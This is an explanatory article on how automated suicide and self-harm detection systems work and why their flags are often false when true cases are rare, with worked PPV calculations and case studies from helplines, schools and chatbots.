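# Accuracy limits of automated suicide and self-harm detection, and training staff to work with them

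## How automated crisis detection works and who acts on it

Automated suicide and self-harm detection uses software to find passages in people's writing that may indicate a risk of suicide or self-injury. Helplines, online clinics, schools and chatbot companies use it. The software usually relies on a text classifier, a program that assigns a piece of writing to a category such as "possible suicide risk". A counsellor, school principal or company reviewer, or sometimes a parent or police officer, then has to decide what to do.

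Services use such software because they receive more text than their staff can read in time. In 2020 the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline responded to about 30% of its chats and 56% of its text messages, according to Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* (2024). If a service answers messages in order of arrival, an urgent one can wait behind a question about an appointment. Volumes are even larger on consumer products. More than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT, according to an estimate reported in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) and based on data released by OpenAI.

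Software does the first sorting, and staff work from the result. What can staff conclude about a person when the software produces a flag, its positive output, and what can they conclude when it doesn't?

### Ideation, self-injury, attempt and death

"Suicide risk" covers several different things, and a system that is good at detecting one may be poor at detecting another. *Definitions*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), distinguishes three of them. Suicidal ideation is thinking about, considering or planning suicide, and ranges from a passive wish to be dead to active planning. A suicide attempt is non-fatal, potentially injurious behaviour towards oneself with intent to die, whether or not it causes injury. Suicide is death from self-injury with intent to die. Non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI), which is distinct from all three, is deliberate injury to one's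 own body without intent to die.

NSSI differs from a suicide attempt in intent, which often goes unrecorded. In its notes on a search query for self-harm in health data, the CDC (2026) calls the query's label "suicide attempt" inappropriate because most diagnosis codes do not specify whether the self-harm was suicidal. Crosby, Ortega and Melanson (2011) had already proposed uniform definitions for the CDC in *Self-directed Violence Surveillance*, because organisations that counted these events could not agree on what they were counting.

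The groups also differ in size and makeup. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) cites 1.2 million people who attempted suicide and nearly 46,000 who died by it in the United States in 2020. Men and boys die by suicide at higher rates, but Crosby and colleagues note that studies find higher rates of suicidal thoughts and non-fatal suicidal behaviour among women and girls. Correctly flagging suicidal thoughts is therefore far from predicting a death by suicide.

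Some systems flag an even wider range of problems. The "crisis" category that Swaminathan and colleagues used includes domestic violence and thoughts of killing someone else, so staff who open a "crisis" alert cannot assume that it concerns suicide.

### One message through the system

In a hypothetical example, a patient writes in an online clinic's chat late on a Tuesday: "No sleep again. I can't keep doing this."

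The software simplifies the text, for instance by reducing "sleeping" and "slept" to "sleep", and passes it to the classifier, which returns a score between 0 and 1. This message scores 0.33. The clinic has set the threshold for raising a flag at 0.20, so the system flags the message. It would not have done so at a threshold of 0.40. Akshay Swaminathan, who led the data science on a real system like this, told Stanford HAI that the threshold is up to the clinical teams who will use the model, not the people who build it.

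A flag becomes an alert when the system passes it to a person who is expected to respond. At the clinic, the alert appears in a channel that crisis specialists watch, with the text, the time and a link to the patient's record. The specialist on duty opens the chat and sees from an earlier message that the patient has a six-week-old baby who wakes every two hours. This makes exhaustion more likely but does not rule out suicidal thoughts, since new parents can also become depressed, so she writes back to ask about them directly. The answer may lead to a phone call that night or to ordinary advice about sleep.

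The 0.33 is easy to misread. It expresses how far the message resembles messages that human labellers had earlier marked as crises. It is not a one-in-three chance that this patient will attempt suicide. (The invented clinic follows, in outline, CMD-1, the triage system that Swaminathan and colleagues built at the US telehealth company Cerebral.)

### Keyword lists, trained classifiers and language models

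The simplest detector flags any text that contains a word or phrase from a list. CARES-MDD, a Cantonese chatbot for people with depression in Hong Kong, works this way. Its list includes "death" and "giving up", according to *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification*. Anyone can inspect such a list and see why the system flagged a message. But the system cannot distinguish a wish to die from the arrangements for a grandmother's funeral, and it would not flag the sleepless patient's message, which contains neither phrase.

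A trained classifier starts from examples. People label some hundreds or thousands of messages as crisis or not, and a statistical procedure works out which features of the text go with which label. In logistic regression, one of the plainer methods, each phrase in a message adds to or subtracts from a running total, and a formula turns the total into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Suppose the total starts at −4.0, because most messages are not crises, "no sleep" adds 0.6, and "keep doing this" adds 2.7. The total is then −0.7 and the score is 0.33. These weights are invented, but real ones come from the data and can surprise the people who run the service. Crisis Text Line, a US helpline that works by text message, trained a set of neural networks (a more elaborate kind of classifier) on conversations that its counsellors had tagged "Suicide" in a survey afterwards. The helpline's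 *Detecting Crisis* reports that many words indicated high risk more strongly than the word "suicide" alone.

The newest approach uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, as a judge. The developer writes instructions describing what counts as a crisis, and the model receives them with the user's message and returns a verdict. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a judge from Verily, a health-technology company that employs eight of the nine authors. It first decides whether a message shows any crisis, then sorts the crises into types such as suicide, self-harm, psychosis or abuse. A language model can take account of phrasing that isn't on any list, but it provides no table of weights that a clinician could check.

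Many services combine these methods. CMD-1, for example, scores a message only if it first matches an entry on a list of 275 words and phrases.

The amount of text a detector processes matters as much as its type. CMD-1 scores single messages, and a program given only "I can't keep doing this" has no information about the baby. Crisis Text Line's early model used only a texter's opening messages. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, a paper on text-based crisis counselling, analyses the whole exchange between a client and a counsellor. Detection can also cover an account's history. In February 2026 Meta announced that Instagram would alert parents when a teenager repeatedly searches for suicide or self-harm topics, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk*.

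Detectors may need to analyze more of a conversation because distress may build without any one alarming sentence. Youth AI Safety Institute's *A new partnership with Crisis Text Line to develop AI safety standards* makes this point about young people in particular. But the software must then keep and process far more of what a person has written. When there is no alert, staff can conclude only that the detector flagged nothing in the text it processed.

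### Who receives the flag, and what it sets off

**Helplines and telehealth.** Here a flag mostly changes the order in which people get help. At Crisis Text Line an algorithm ranks the queue, and texters who indicated a high risk of suicide reached a counsellor within 25 seconds on average, according to Crisis Text Line (2020). Texters without a flag still reach a counsellor, but later. The counsellor asks whether the texter has thoughts of suicide, the means, a plan and a timeframe. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* defines "imminent risk" as all of these together, which is much narrower than ideation. The helpline turns to emergency services only after this conversation, when the answers point to immediate danger and the counsellor cannot de-escalate.

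In telehealth, by contrast, the alert goes to a crisis specialist or clinician who can open the patient's record. Some researchers would give the software a larger role. *When AI Listens First* (2026) examines language models as a helpline's first point of contact, where they would offer emotional support as well as sort callers, but it uses a theoretical model of a queue rather than a working service.

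**School monitoring.** Schools buy software that scans students' emails, documents, searches or social media posts and sends administrators an alert with the student's name and the flagged text. O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, reviewed the websites of 14 companies that sell it in the United States. Twelve advertised monitoring around the clock, in and out of school, and ten offered after-hours alerts to designated administrators. Only six reported having their own human review team. With the other eight, the first person to read the flagged text may well be a principal at home in the evening, with no clinical training.

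Four of the companies also produced a "wellness" or "risk" score for each student, which turns a series of flags into something like an ongoing profile of the child. Two said that they contact law enforcement after hours "as needed". These details come from marketing material that O'Daffer and colleagues collected in the first half of 2024, and practice may differ. Unlike people who contact a helpline, the students have not asked anyone for help, and nobody reviews their activity unless a flag appears.

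**Consumer chatbots.** A flag first changes the chatbot's own behaviour. The chatbot may show a helpline number, and ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports that OpenAI also routes sensitive chats to safer versions of its model. A flag can also lead to alerts to people with no professional role. Parents can receive alerts about a linked teenager's account. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional scheme in which an adult user can name a friend or relative, who gets a short notice without the transcript after trained reviewers have looked at the case. NPR found that a new user could set up an account without hearing of the scheme.

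**Specialised mental-health apps** vary the most. In CARES-MDD, a flag suspends the chatbot's normal replies and brings up a screen of crisis hotlines that users can dial directly. The research team reviews the chatbot's content and responses weekly. The chat app Alongside, which US schools provide for their students, alerts a member of staff instead. EdSurge reports that Brittani Phillips, a middle school counsellor in Florida, received a "severe" alert about an eighth grader at around seven in the evening. She spent the evening on the phone with the boy's mother, trying to work out how vulnerable he was, and also called the police. Phillips believes the episode built trust with the family, and the boy now greets her in the hallway. This is only one case, and it went well, but it illustrates how much staff may have to do within hours of a student typing a few lines.

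### Counting right and wrong flags

Evaluators measure how often a system errs by comparing its output with a reference label, the human judgement or recorded outcome that they treat as the truth. Each item then falls into one of four cells. In this invented example, a service screens 1,000 messages, 100 of which are true cases.

| | True case | Not a case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | 90 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 135 |
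| **No flag** | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a false alarm, and a false negative is a missed case. The usual measures are all ratios of these numbers:

- **Base rate:** the share of all items that are true cases, 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- **Sensitivity**, also called recall: the share of true cases that the system flags, 90 of 100, or 90%.
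- **Specificity:** the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, 855 of 900, or 95%.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV)**, also called precision: the share of flags that are true cases, 90 of 135, or about 67%.
- **Negative predictive value (NPV):** the share of unflagged items that are truly non-cases, 855 of 865, or about 98.8%.
- **Accuracy:** the share of all items that the system gets right, 945 of 1,000, or 94.5%.

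Published evaluations also report the F1 score and the area under the curve (AUC). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV, about 0.77 here. The AUC does not depend on any threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people not at risk whom it leaves unflagged. Staff can see whether the software flagged someone, but they need to judge whether that person is at risk. For a flagged person, the relevant measure is PPV, the share of flagged people who are at risk. For an unflagged person, it is NPV, the share of unflagged people who are not at risk. Developers do not always report these values. Crisis Text Line announced that its early model identified 86% of people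 at severe imminent risk, which is a sensitivity, but did not include a PPV in the announcement.

PPV and NPV also depend on the base rate, which is a property of the population, not the software. Nelson and colleagues tested their judge on 1,800 simulated messages and counted 9 missed cases and 7 false alarms, a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. They wrote the test set so that exactly half of the messages were crises, but crises made up 0.55% of the patient messages Cerebral received in October 2022. According to OpenAI's own figure, reported by ConsumerAffairs, about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have chats that show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

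## What a flag is evidence of: labels, outcomes and what people do not write

Sensitivity, PPV and the other measures depend on what the evaluators counted as a true case. In detection, a true case is a text that expresses suicidal thoughts, which a reader can check from the text itself. In prediction, it is a person who later attempts suicide or dies by it, which evaluators can check only after the follow-up period. Helplines, clinics and chatbot companies mostly use detection classifiers, but people can easily mistake their flags for predictions.

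Expressing suicidal thoughts is a weak predictor of dying by suicide. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies covering 4.7 million people, 5,811 of whom died by suicide. Treated as a test for later suicide, expressed ideation had a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 86%. In the 29 studies that followed people forward in time, 1.7% of those who had expressed ideation died by suicide over an average of 9.1 years. The share was 3.9% in psychiatric samples and 0.3% in other samples. Sensitivity ranged from 0 to 97% across studies, so the pooled figures are rough. Even a detector that never made a mistake about whether someone had expressed suicidal thoughts would predict suicide only about this well. Over nine years, roughly 98 of every 100 people it flagged would not die by suicide.

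One reason is that suicidal thoughts are common among people who seek help. Hayward, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide*, recorded them in 76.4% of emergency presentations and 33.4% of routine referrals at a general psychiatry service in Scotland. Of the 3,045 patients whom the service assessed or considered in the study period, two died by suicide during the episode of care that followed. A flag for suicidal thoughts would have been correct for about three in four emergency patients but would have barely helped staff tell who would die. The flag could still have been worth acting on. McHugh and colleagues argue that people who express suicidal thoughts are communicating serious distress and need a careful assessment, whether or not those thoughts are predictive.

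### Where reference labels come from

Even for detection, someone has to decide which texts are true cases. Often a clinician or counsellor does this by rating a conversation after reading it or taking part in it. These raters are trained, but they may be busy, and they may know things about the person that are not in the text.

A cheaper method is to pay members of the public to rate posts against written instructions. Usually several people rate each post, and the majority view becomes its label. The raters see only the post. Taking the majority view also loses how far they disagreed, so a post that three of five people marked as suicidal enters the data as the same "yes" as a post that all five marked.

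Labelling posts by forum takes even less work. Researchers label every post in a forum for suicidal people as a true case and every post in some unrelated forum as a non-case, without anyone reading them. This mislabels posts by a bereaved father who writes in the first forum to comfort a stranger, and by a suicidal person who writes in a gardening forum. A classifier can then score well by learning to tell the two forums apart, which is easier than recognising suicidal thoughts.

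Researchers can also ask people directly, but the answers depend on the question. *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* describes a survey of 1,570 people, 332 of whom answered "no" when asked whether they had ever seriously thought about killing themselves. When given a list of more specific thoughts, 46 of them (14%) chose "I should kill myself" or "maybe I should". About 9% of those who had answered "yes" reported passive thoughts at most.

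A later hospital admission or death is a matter of record, but the intent behind it often isn't, as the CDC's remarks on diagnosis codes suggest. *Clinical Prediction of Suicide and Undetermined Death*, which traced deaths among former patients of a substance abuse clinic, counted 45 suicides and about twice as many deaths of undetermined intent, some of which may also have been suicides. McHugh and colleagues add that a coroner may be more likely to reach a verdict of suicide if the person had a known history of suicidal thoughts. The label would then depend partly on the warning sign that researchers were using it to test.

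Disagreement over labels limits the accuracy that can be measured. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 conversations express suicidal thoughts, and counsellors mark 80 of them, miss 20, and mark 20 other conversations by mistake. A perfect classifier would flag the right 100, but scored against the counsellors' labels it would have 20 false positives and 20 false negatives, so its measured sensitivity and PPV would both be 80%. A classifier that copied all the counsellors' mistakes would score 100%. When a vendor reports near-perfect agreement with labels that people would dispute, a buyer should ask who made the labels and how often a second rater agreed with the first.

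### Re-reading a crisis line's errors

University of Utah researchers studied this problem in 5,992 encounters from SafeUT, a text-based crisis service, held between June 2020 and April 2021 (*A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, 2023). SafeUT's counsellors, who were licensed or licence-eligible clinical social workers, had rated each encounter as low risk, moderate risk, high risk or emergency referral. The researchers merged the last three ratings into "higher risk", which covered 14.7% of encounters, and trained two classifiers to reproduce the resulting labels. One was a neural network built on RoBERTa, a language model of that period, and the other was a logistic regression on single words and word pairs.

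On encounters held back from training, the neural network had an AUC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 62% and a PPV of 60%. The logistic regression had almost the same AUC, 0.88, but a sensitivity of only 40%. Developers now have much stronger language models, so these scores are mainly of historical interest. Four reviewers then re-read all 65 test encounters on which the neural network and the counsellor had disagreed, and this review is of more lasting value.

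Of the 33 false positives, 20 (60.6%) contained signs of suicidality, as did 24 (75%) of the 32 false negatives. In 20 (62.5%) of the false negatives, however, the client's initial concern had been resolved by the end. The reviewers also rated each encounter themselves, and they rated 15 of the false negatives as lower risk, as the network had. The paper's figures for the false positives are inconsistent. The table lists 13 as rated higher risk, but the text gives only 40% as rated lower risk, which would leave about 20 as higher. With either figure, the reviewers agreed with the network rather than the counsellor in roughly half of the 65 disagreements (28 to 35).

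This doesn't mean the counsellors were careless. A client may arrive with suicidal thoughts and leave much calmer, and a rater who focuses on the worst moment will choose a different label from one who focuses on the end. SafeUT told its counsellors to rate the encounter as a whole, which allows either approach. Counsellors may also have known about a client's earlier contacts with the service, which the network did not process. In 14 of the 33 false positives, the client stopped replying, so the counsellor had to rate an unfinished conversation. In one example, which the researchers fictionalised to protect the client, the person confirms suicidal intent and then stops replying. The network's score rises, but the counsellor's label is "lower risk". The conversation therefore counts as a false positive in the evaluation, although many supervisors would want an alert for it.

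The network's measured accuracy depends on whose labels are used. The test set held about 600 encounters, about 88 of them labelled "higher risk". By a rough calculation, replacing the counsellors' ratings with the reviewers' on the 65 disputed encounters, using the lower figure of 13, raises the network's sensitivity from about 64% to 80% and its PPV from about 63% to 78%, with no change to the software.

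That comparison is biased in the network's favour because the reviewers read only the disagreements. Their corrections could turn an error into a success, but could not turn a success into an error. Any risk that both the network and the counsellor overlooked would have stayed uncorrected. The Utah researchers suggest, plausibly, that the network learned real indicators of risk despite inconsistent labels. Testing this properly would require new ratings of a sample of all the encounters, including those where the network and the counsellor agreed.

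### Predicting attempts and deaths

Prediction is harder. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies with 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Self-harm here includes injury with or without intent to die. The models classed as low risk more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide, and Spittal and colleagues judged the models no better than the older questionnaires and scoring scales.

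*Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) had reached a similar result for suicide deaths alone. It pooled 102 models, including machine learning, simple scales and clinicians' judgement. In the 36 studies that followed a group forward in time, the PPV was 2.8%, so about 34 of every 35 predictions of suicide were false. Machine learning did somewhat better than the other methods, but the difference could have been due to chance.

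| Pooled estimate | Outcome | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spittal and colleagues, cohort studies | Suicide | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Spittal and colleagues, cohort studies | Hospital-treated self-harm | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Corke and colleagues | Suicide | 44% | 84% | 2.8% |

The two reviews used different methods, so the difference between 6% and 2.8% is not evidence of progress between 2021 and 2025. Spittal and colleagues calculated PPV from a one-year suicide rate of 0.7%, which is high because many of the studies followed psychiatric patients. Corke and colleagues pooled the PPVs of studies with follow-ups of varying length. The models they reviewed were also exploratory, meaning that researchers tested them on the same data they had used to fit them, which tends to overstate a model's accuracy.

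Study design can also make a model look better. In a case-control study, researchers choose how many cases and non-cases to include, often equal numbers. In a cohort study, they take a group without setting that balance and see what happens to its members. For self-harm, Spittal and colleagues found a pooled sensitivity of 82% and an AUC of 0.93 in case-control studies, compared with 46% and 0.80 in cohort studies. A model can also have a high AUC and a very low PPV. *Role of machine learning algorithms in suicide risk prediction* (Ehtemam, Sadeghi Esfahlani and colleagues, 2024) lists AUCs of up to 0.97 across 41 studies. One of these, a South Korean model built on health-insurance data, had an AUC above 0.8, but fewer than 1 in 100 of its positive predictions were correct.

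The finding that most later cases had been classed as low risk may partly reflect the threshold used. Where a study reported several thresholds, Spittal and colleagues used the one that marks the top 5% of scores, because that choice is common in the field. A threshold that strict will almost inevitably miss many cases. A lower one would catch more, but it would also add false positives when most positive predictions were already wrong. The quality of the evidence is also a concern, because Spittal and colleagues rated only 3 of the 53 studies as having a low risk of bias.

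These models mostly use health records, insurance claims and national registries, with variables such as diagnoses, prescriptions and past admissions. A few of the 53 studies used free text, but it came from medical records rather than messages. So neither meta-analysis measures how well a text classifier detects suicidal thoughts. They do show that years of medical history are not enough to predict who will die by suicide, and it would be surprising if one chat message did better.

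### From one year to one day

Staff who open an alert usually need to know about tonight, not next year. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, calculated what happens to predictions as the time window shrinks. Their figures come from a model, not from a trial in which anybody counted false positives. They took published suicide rates for patients recently discharged from psychiatric hospital, one of the highest-risk groups in medicine. They combined these with a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79%, from a meta-analysis by Large and colleagues of studies that sorted psychiatric patients into high and low risk. The formula is

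PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

For one week, the base rate is about 0.057%. The proportion of true positives is 0.56 × 0.00057, or about 0.00032, and the proportion of false positives is 0.21 × 0.99943, or about 0.21. Dividing 0.21 by 0.00032 gives roughly 660 false positives for each true positive.

| Time after discharge | Base rate of suicide | PPV | False positives per correct prediction |
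|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.008% | 0.02% | about 4,600 |
| 1 week | 0.06% | 0.15% | about 660 |
| 1 month | 0.17% | 0.45% | about 220 |
| 3 months | 0.28% | 0.74% | about 135 |
| 1 year | 0.48% | 1.28% | about 77 |

Sensitivity and specificity are the same in every row, so the change comes entirely from the base rate. Fewer people die in a day than in a year, while the number classed as high risk stays the same. Someone classed as high risk who dies three months after discharge counts as a false positive in the one-day row and a correct prediction in the one-year row. Teismann and colleagues had no measured one-day suicide rate, so they used the first week's rate. They think the true one-day ratio is, if anything, worse, and describe 4,600 as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

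The calculation's weak point is its assumption that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. Large and colleagues' studies followed patients for 63 months on average and used risk categories based largely on lasting characteristics. A message in which someone describes a plan for that evening is a different kind of evidence, and might distinguish people at risk much better over a day than over five years. McHugh and colleagues leave open whether ideation measured closer to the event would be a better predictor. But to bring the one-day ratio down to 77, specificity would have to rise from 79% to about 99.7% with no loss of sensitivity. Although the calculation does not show that an urgent message can wait, it does show that a general "high risk" category gives staff very little information about the next 24 hours, which is one reason clinical guidelines advise against using such categories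 to decide who gets care.

### Are the false positives really false?

In all of these counts, a false positive is a mistake. Haghish, Laeng and Czajkowski (2023), in *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?*, argue that many false positives are people at real risk who have not attempted suicide yet. They used a survey in which 10,832 Norwegian school pupils aged 12 to 20 were asked in 1992 whether they had ever tried to take their own life, and about 8% said yes. The researchers trained a model to identify these pupils from their other answers, on subjects such as depression, loneliness, eating, substance use, family and school. Its false positives were pupils who had said no but whose other answers resembled those of the pupils who had said yes.

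The pupils answered the survey again two years later. At a lenient threshold, with a specificity of 60%, the false positives were 2.96 times as likely to report a first attempt as the pupils the model had correctly left unflagged. At a strict threshold, with a specificity of 97.5%, they were 7.22 times as likely. The false positives also resembled the true positives more closely in depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts as the threshold became stricter.

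This is a good reason not to dismiss someone because a flag turned out to be "wrong". But staff can't work out from a relative risk alone how many flagged people will attempt suicide. Teismann and colleagues describe a study of more than 80,000 people in which those who reported thoughts of death or self-harm almost every day were ten times as likely to die by suicide over four years as those who reported none. The rates were 10 in 3,000 and 1 in 3,000, so 99.7% of the higher-risk group did not die by suicide in that time.

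The Norwegian result also applies only partly to text classifiers. Haghish and colleagues expect it to hold when a model is accurate, has a strict threshold and draws on many lasting causes of suicidal behaviour. A long questionnaire about a teenager's life can cover many of those causes, but a single chat message usually can't. A student flagged for writing about hopelessness may well resemble the Norwegian false positives, but there is no reason to think that a student flagged for quoting a song lyric does. SafeUT's false positives look more like the student who wrote about hopelessness, since most of them contained signs of suicidality, but they came from a crisis line, where most people who write are already in distress.

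The outcome was also a single yes-or-no answer, which could be wrong. Some pupils may have attempted suicide before 1992, denied it then and admitted it in 1994. They would count as false positives who later made a first attempt, even though the model had classified them correctly from the start.

### What people do not write

A text classifier cannot detect suicidal thoughts that a person never puts into words. It is uncertain how often this happens before a suicide, because studies measure different things. McHugh and colleagues report a sensitivity of 41%, which means that about 60% of the people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal ideation in earlier assessments or records. Outside psychiatric settings, the share was nearly 80%. Follow-up often lasted for years, and McHugh and colleagues think it likely that in many cases the thoughts emerged later, closer to the death, rather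 than being hidden at the time.

Studies of people who died by suicide give very different figures for how many did not disclose suicidal thoughts beforehand. Hayward and colleagues cite a retrospective study in which almost 80% of psychiatric inpatients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their last verbal communication. A study cited in *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults* found that 27% of adults who died by suicide had not talked about their thoughts with a confidant, and 8% had denied them when a doctor asked. In Sweden, *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions* reports that only 24% of people who died by suicide had any mention of suicidality in their records from specialist physical healthcare over their last two years. That figure measures what staff wrote down, which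 may differ from what patients would have disclosed. Around a third of these people had contact with a doctor in such care in their last month, but most of their records contained no assessment of suicide risk, so many may never have had the chance to disclose or deny anything.

Surveys of living people vary almost as much. *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure* found that 48% of adults with suicidal thoughts had not told anyone. *Predictors and patterns of suicidal ideation disclosures among American adults* (Rodriguez, Bandel and colleagues, 2024) found that 75.6% of 1,074 people who had ever had such thoughts had told someone. People who agree to take part in research on suicide may be more open than others, so the true share who tell no one could be higher than surveys suggest.

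Disclosure also varies between groups. In Rodriguez and colleagues' sample, Black and Hispanic participants were less likely than White participants to have disclosed. *Transcultural differences in suicide attempts among children and adolescents* covered 148 young people who had attempted suicide. Among those without a migration background, 93% of the patients in Vienna had told someone beforehand, compared with 35% in Istanbul. If people are as selective in writing as they are in speech, a classifier that works equally well on every group's messages will still miss more people in some groups than in others.

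Non-disclosure limits what better software can achieve. Suppose that 41% of the people who will die by suicide express ideation in text that a classifier processes, and that the classifier detects 90% of them. It then flags 0.90 × 0.41, or about 37%, of those who will die. Perfect detection would raise this only to 41%. The limit is not exact, because a classifier may also pick up indirect signs, such as a message about exhaustion or being a burden, but it will then flag many more people who are not suicidal. What people type may also differ from what they tell a doctor. *Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use* cites two studies of young people in which those who went online for help with suicidal feelings were less likely to disclose them or seek treatment offline. For some of them, what they type may be the only detectable sign.

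Suppose two students each write "I'm fine, just tired." One is tired, and the other has decided not to tell anyone how he feels. The classifier gives both the same score because their text is identical, so neither a different threshold nor more training data could separate them. In other cases there may be nothing to conceal. Teismann and colleagues cite studies in which 11% to 17% of people who had attempted suicide reported neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand. A counsellor who knows the second student may notice that something is wrong and ask him about it, although he may deny it to her as well.

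## Why most flags can be false when accuracy is high

Most of a classifier's flags could still be false even if every label were right and everyone at risk wrote openly. True cases are rare in most text, so a classifier that catches most of a handful of real cases can raise more false flags than true ones by wrongly flagging a small share of thousands of harmless messages.

### From error rates to PPV

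Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how large this effect is. Here the starting probability is the base rate, and the evidence is the flag. True cases that the classifier flags make up a share of all screened messages equal to sensitivity × base rate. Harmless messages that it flags by mistake make up a share equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate). These two groups include every flag, so PPV is the first share divided by the sum of the two. Teismann and colleagues applied this formula to shrinking time windows.

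The rule is easier to apply with odds. A base rate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. A flag multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the classifier is to flag a true case than a non-case. The ratio equals sensitivity / (1 − specificity), so a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a ratio of 18. If 10% of messages are true cases, the odds are 1 to 9 before a flag and 18 to 9 after it, a PPV of 67%. If one message in 1,000 is a true case, the odds after a flag are 18 to 999, a PPV of less than 2%.

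### One filter at several base rates

When Nelson and colleagues tested Verily's filter, the step that sorts crises into types had a sensitivity of 96.7% for suicide, a specificity of 97.8% and a PPV of 87.5%, with 17 false positives and 4 false negatives. A PPV of 87.5% means that 12.5% of the flags were false, so 17 false positives imply 136 flags, of which 119 were correct. The sorting step received 898 simulated messages, so subtracting the 136 flags and 4 false negatives leaves 758 true negatives.

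| | Suicide | Not suicide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | 119 | 17 | 136 |
| **No flag** | 4 | 758 | 762 |
| **Total** | 123 | 775 | 898 |

About one message in seven was a true case. Suppose instead that 10,000 people each send one message to a service, and 100 of them (1%) express suicidal thoughts. With the same error rates, the filter flags about 97 of those 100 people and 2.2% of the other 9,900, or about 218 people. Only 31% of the flags are correct. If just 10 of the 10,000 people are true cases, about 4% of the flags are correct.

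These error rates don't quite apply to a whole service, because they come from the 898 messages that the first step had already flagged as crises. Nearly all the non-cases among them were crises of another kind, such as abuse or psychosis, which are harder to distinguish from suicide than routine messages, such as questions about appointments. On all 1,800 test messages, the complete filter had a sensitivity of 94.4% and a specificity of 99.0% for suicide, and about one message in 14 was a true case.

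| Base rate | PPV with the sorting step's error rates | PPV with the complete filter's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| As tested | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 1% | 31% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 8.5% |
| 0.05% | 2% | 4% |

The last row matches the estimate in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, even the complete filter would raise more than 20 false flags for every true one. OpenAI does not publish a PPV for its detector, but acknowledges in a footnote that it must tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

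Nelson and colleagues made similar projections for crises of any kind. At a base rate of 0.5%, they expected a PPV of 38%, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% to 57%. The interval is wide because the estimate of specificity is based on only 7 false positives among 900 non-crisis messages. When they tried the filter on 794 messages from an NVIDIA safety dataset, sensitivity hardly changed, but specificity fell from 99.2% to 85.9%. This lowered the projected PPV at the same base rate to 3.4%. They concluded that people would have to review the alerts.

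Where true cases are common, a much weaker classifier can have a high PPV. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) tested a model on machine translations of 60 calls, 18 of them high-risk. The model found 16 of the 18 and raised 6 false alarms among the other 42. Its specificity was only 86%, but its PPV was 73%, because nearly a third of the calls were high-risk. At a base rate of 1%, the same error rates would give a PPV of about 6%. These figures are rough, because with only 18 high-risk calls, a single one changes sensitivity by more than five percentage points.

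### Raising the base rate in stages

A service with few true cases can still reach a usable PPV if it screens messages twice. Cerebral's base rate of 0.55% is odds of about 1 to 181. Swaminathan and colleagues report that CMD-1's keyword list let through 99.3% of the crises and 9% of everything else, a likelihood ratio of 11. This raised the odds to about 1 to 16 and the PPV to about 6%. The logistic regression then screened the remaining messages with a sensitivity and specificity of about 97%. Its likelihood ratio of about 32 raised the odds to roughly 2 to 1, which agrees with the 66% PPV the researchers calculated from crisis specialists' reviews of live flags.

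The two ratios can be multiplied here because the researchers measured the second one on messages that had passed the first stage. A second detector that responds to the same phrases as the first would add little, even if each did well in its own test. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes a similar design in Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose first model favours recall and whose second, a slower language model, favours precision.

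### What accuracy, F1 and AUC leave out

Accuracy is the share of all messages classified correctly, so leaving an appointment request unflagged counts as much as flagging a suicidal message. Early (2022) points out in *AI could help predict suicides* that if 1% of patients are high-risk, a model that always predicts "no risk" is 99% accurate. At a base rate of 0.05%, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate. The complete Verily filter would find 94% of the true cases but be only 99.0% accurate, so a buyer who chose by accuracy would pick the program that flags nothing.

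Researchers still use accuracy as a measure. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language models in mental health, uses accuracy alone to score how well models classify types of crisis. It adds F1 and recall when scoring how well they classify the severity of suicide risk.

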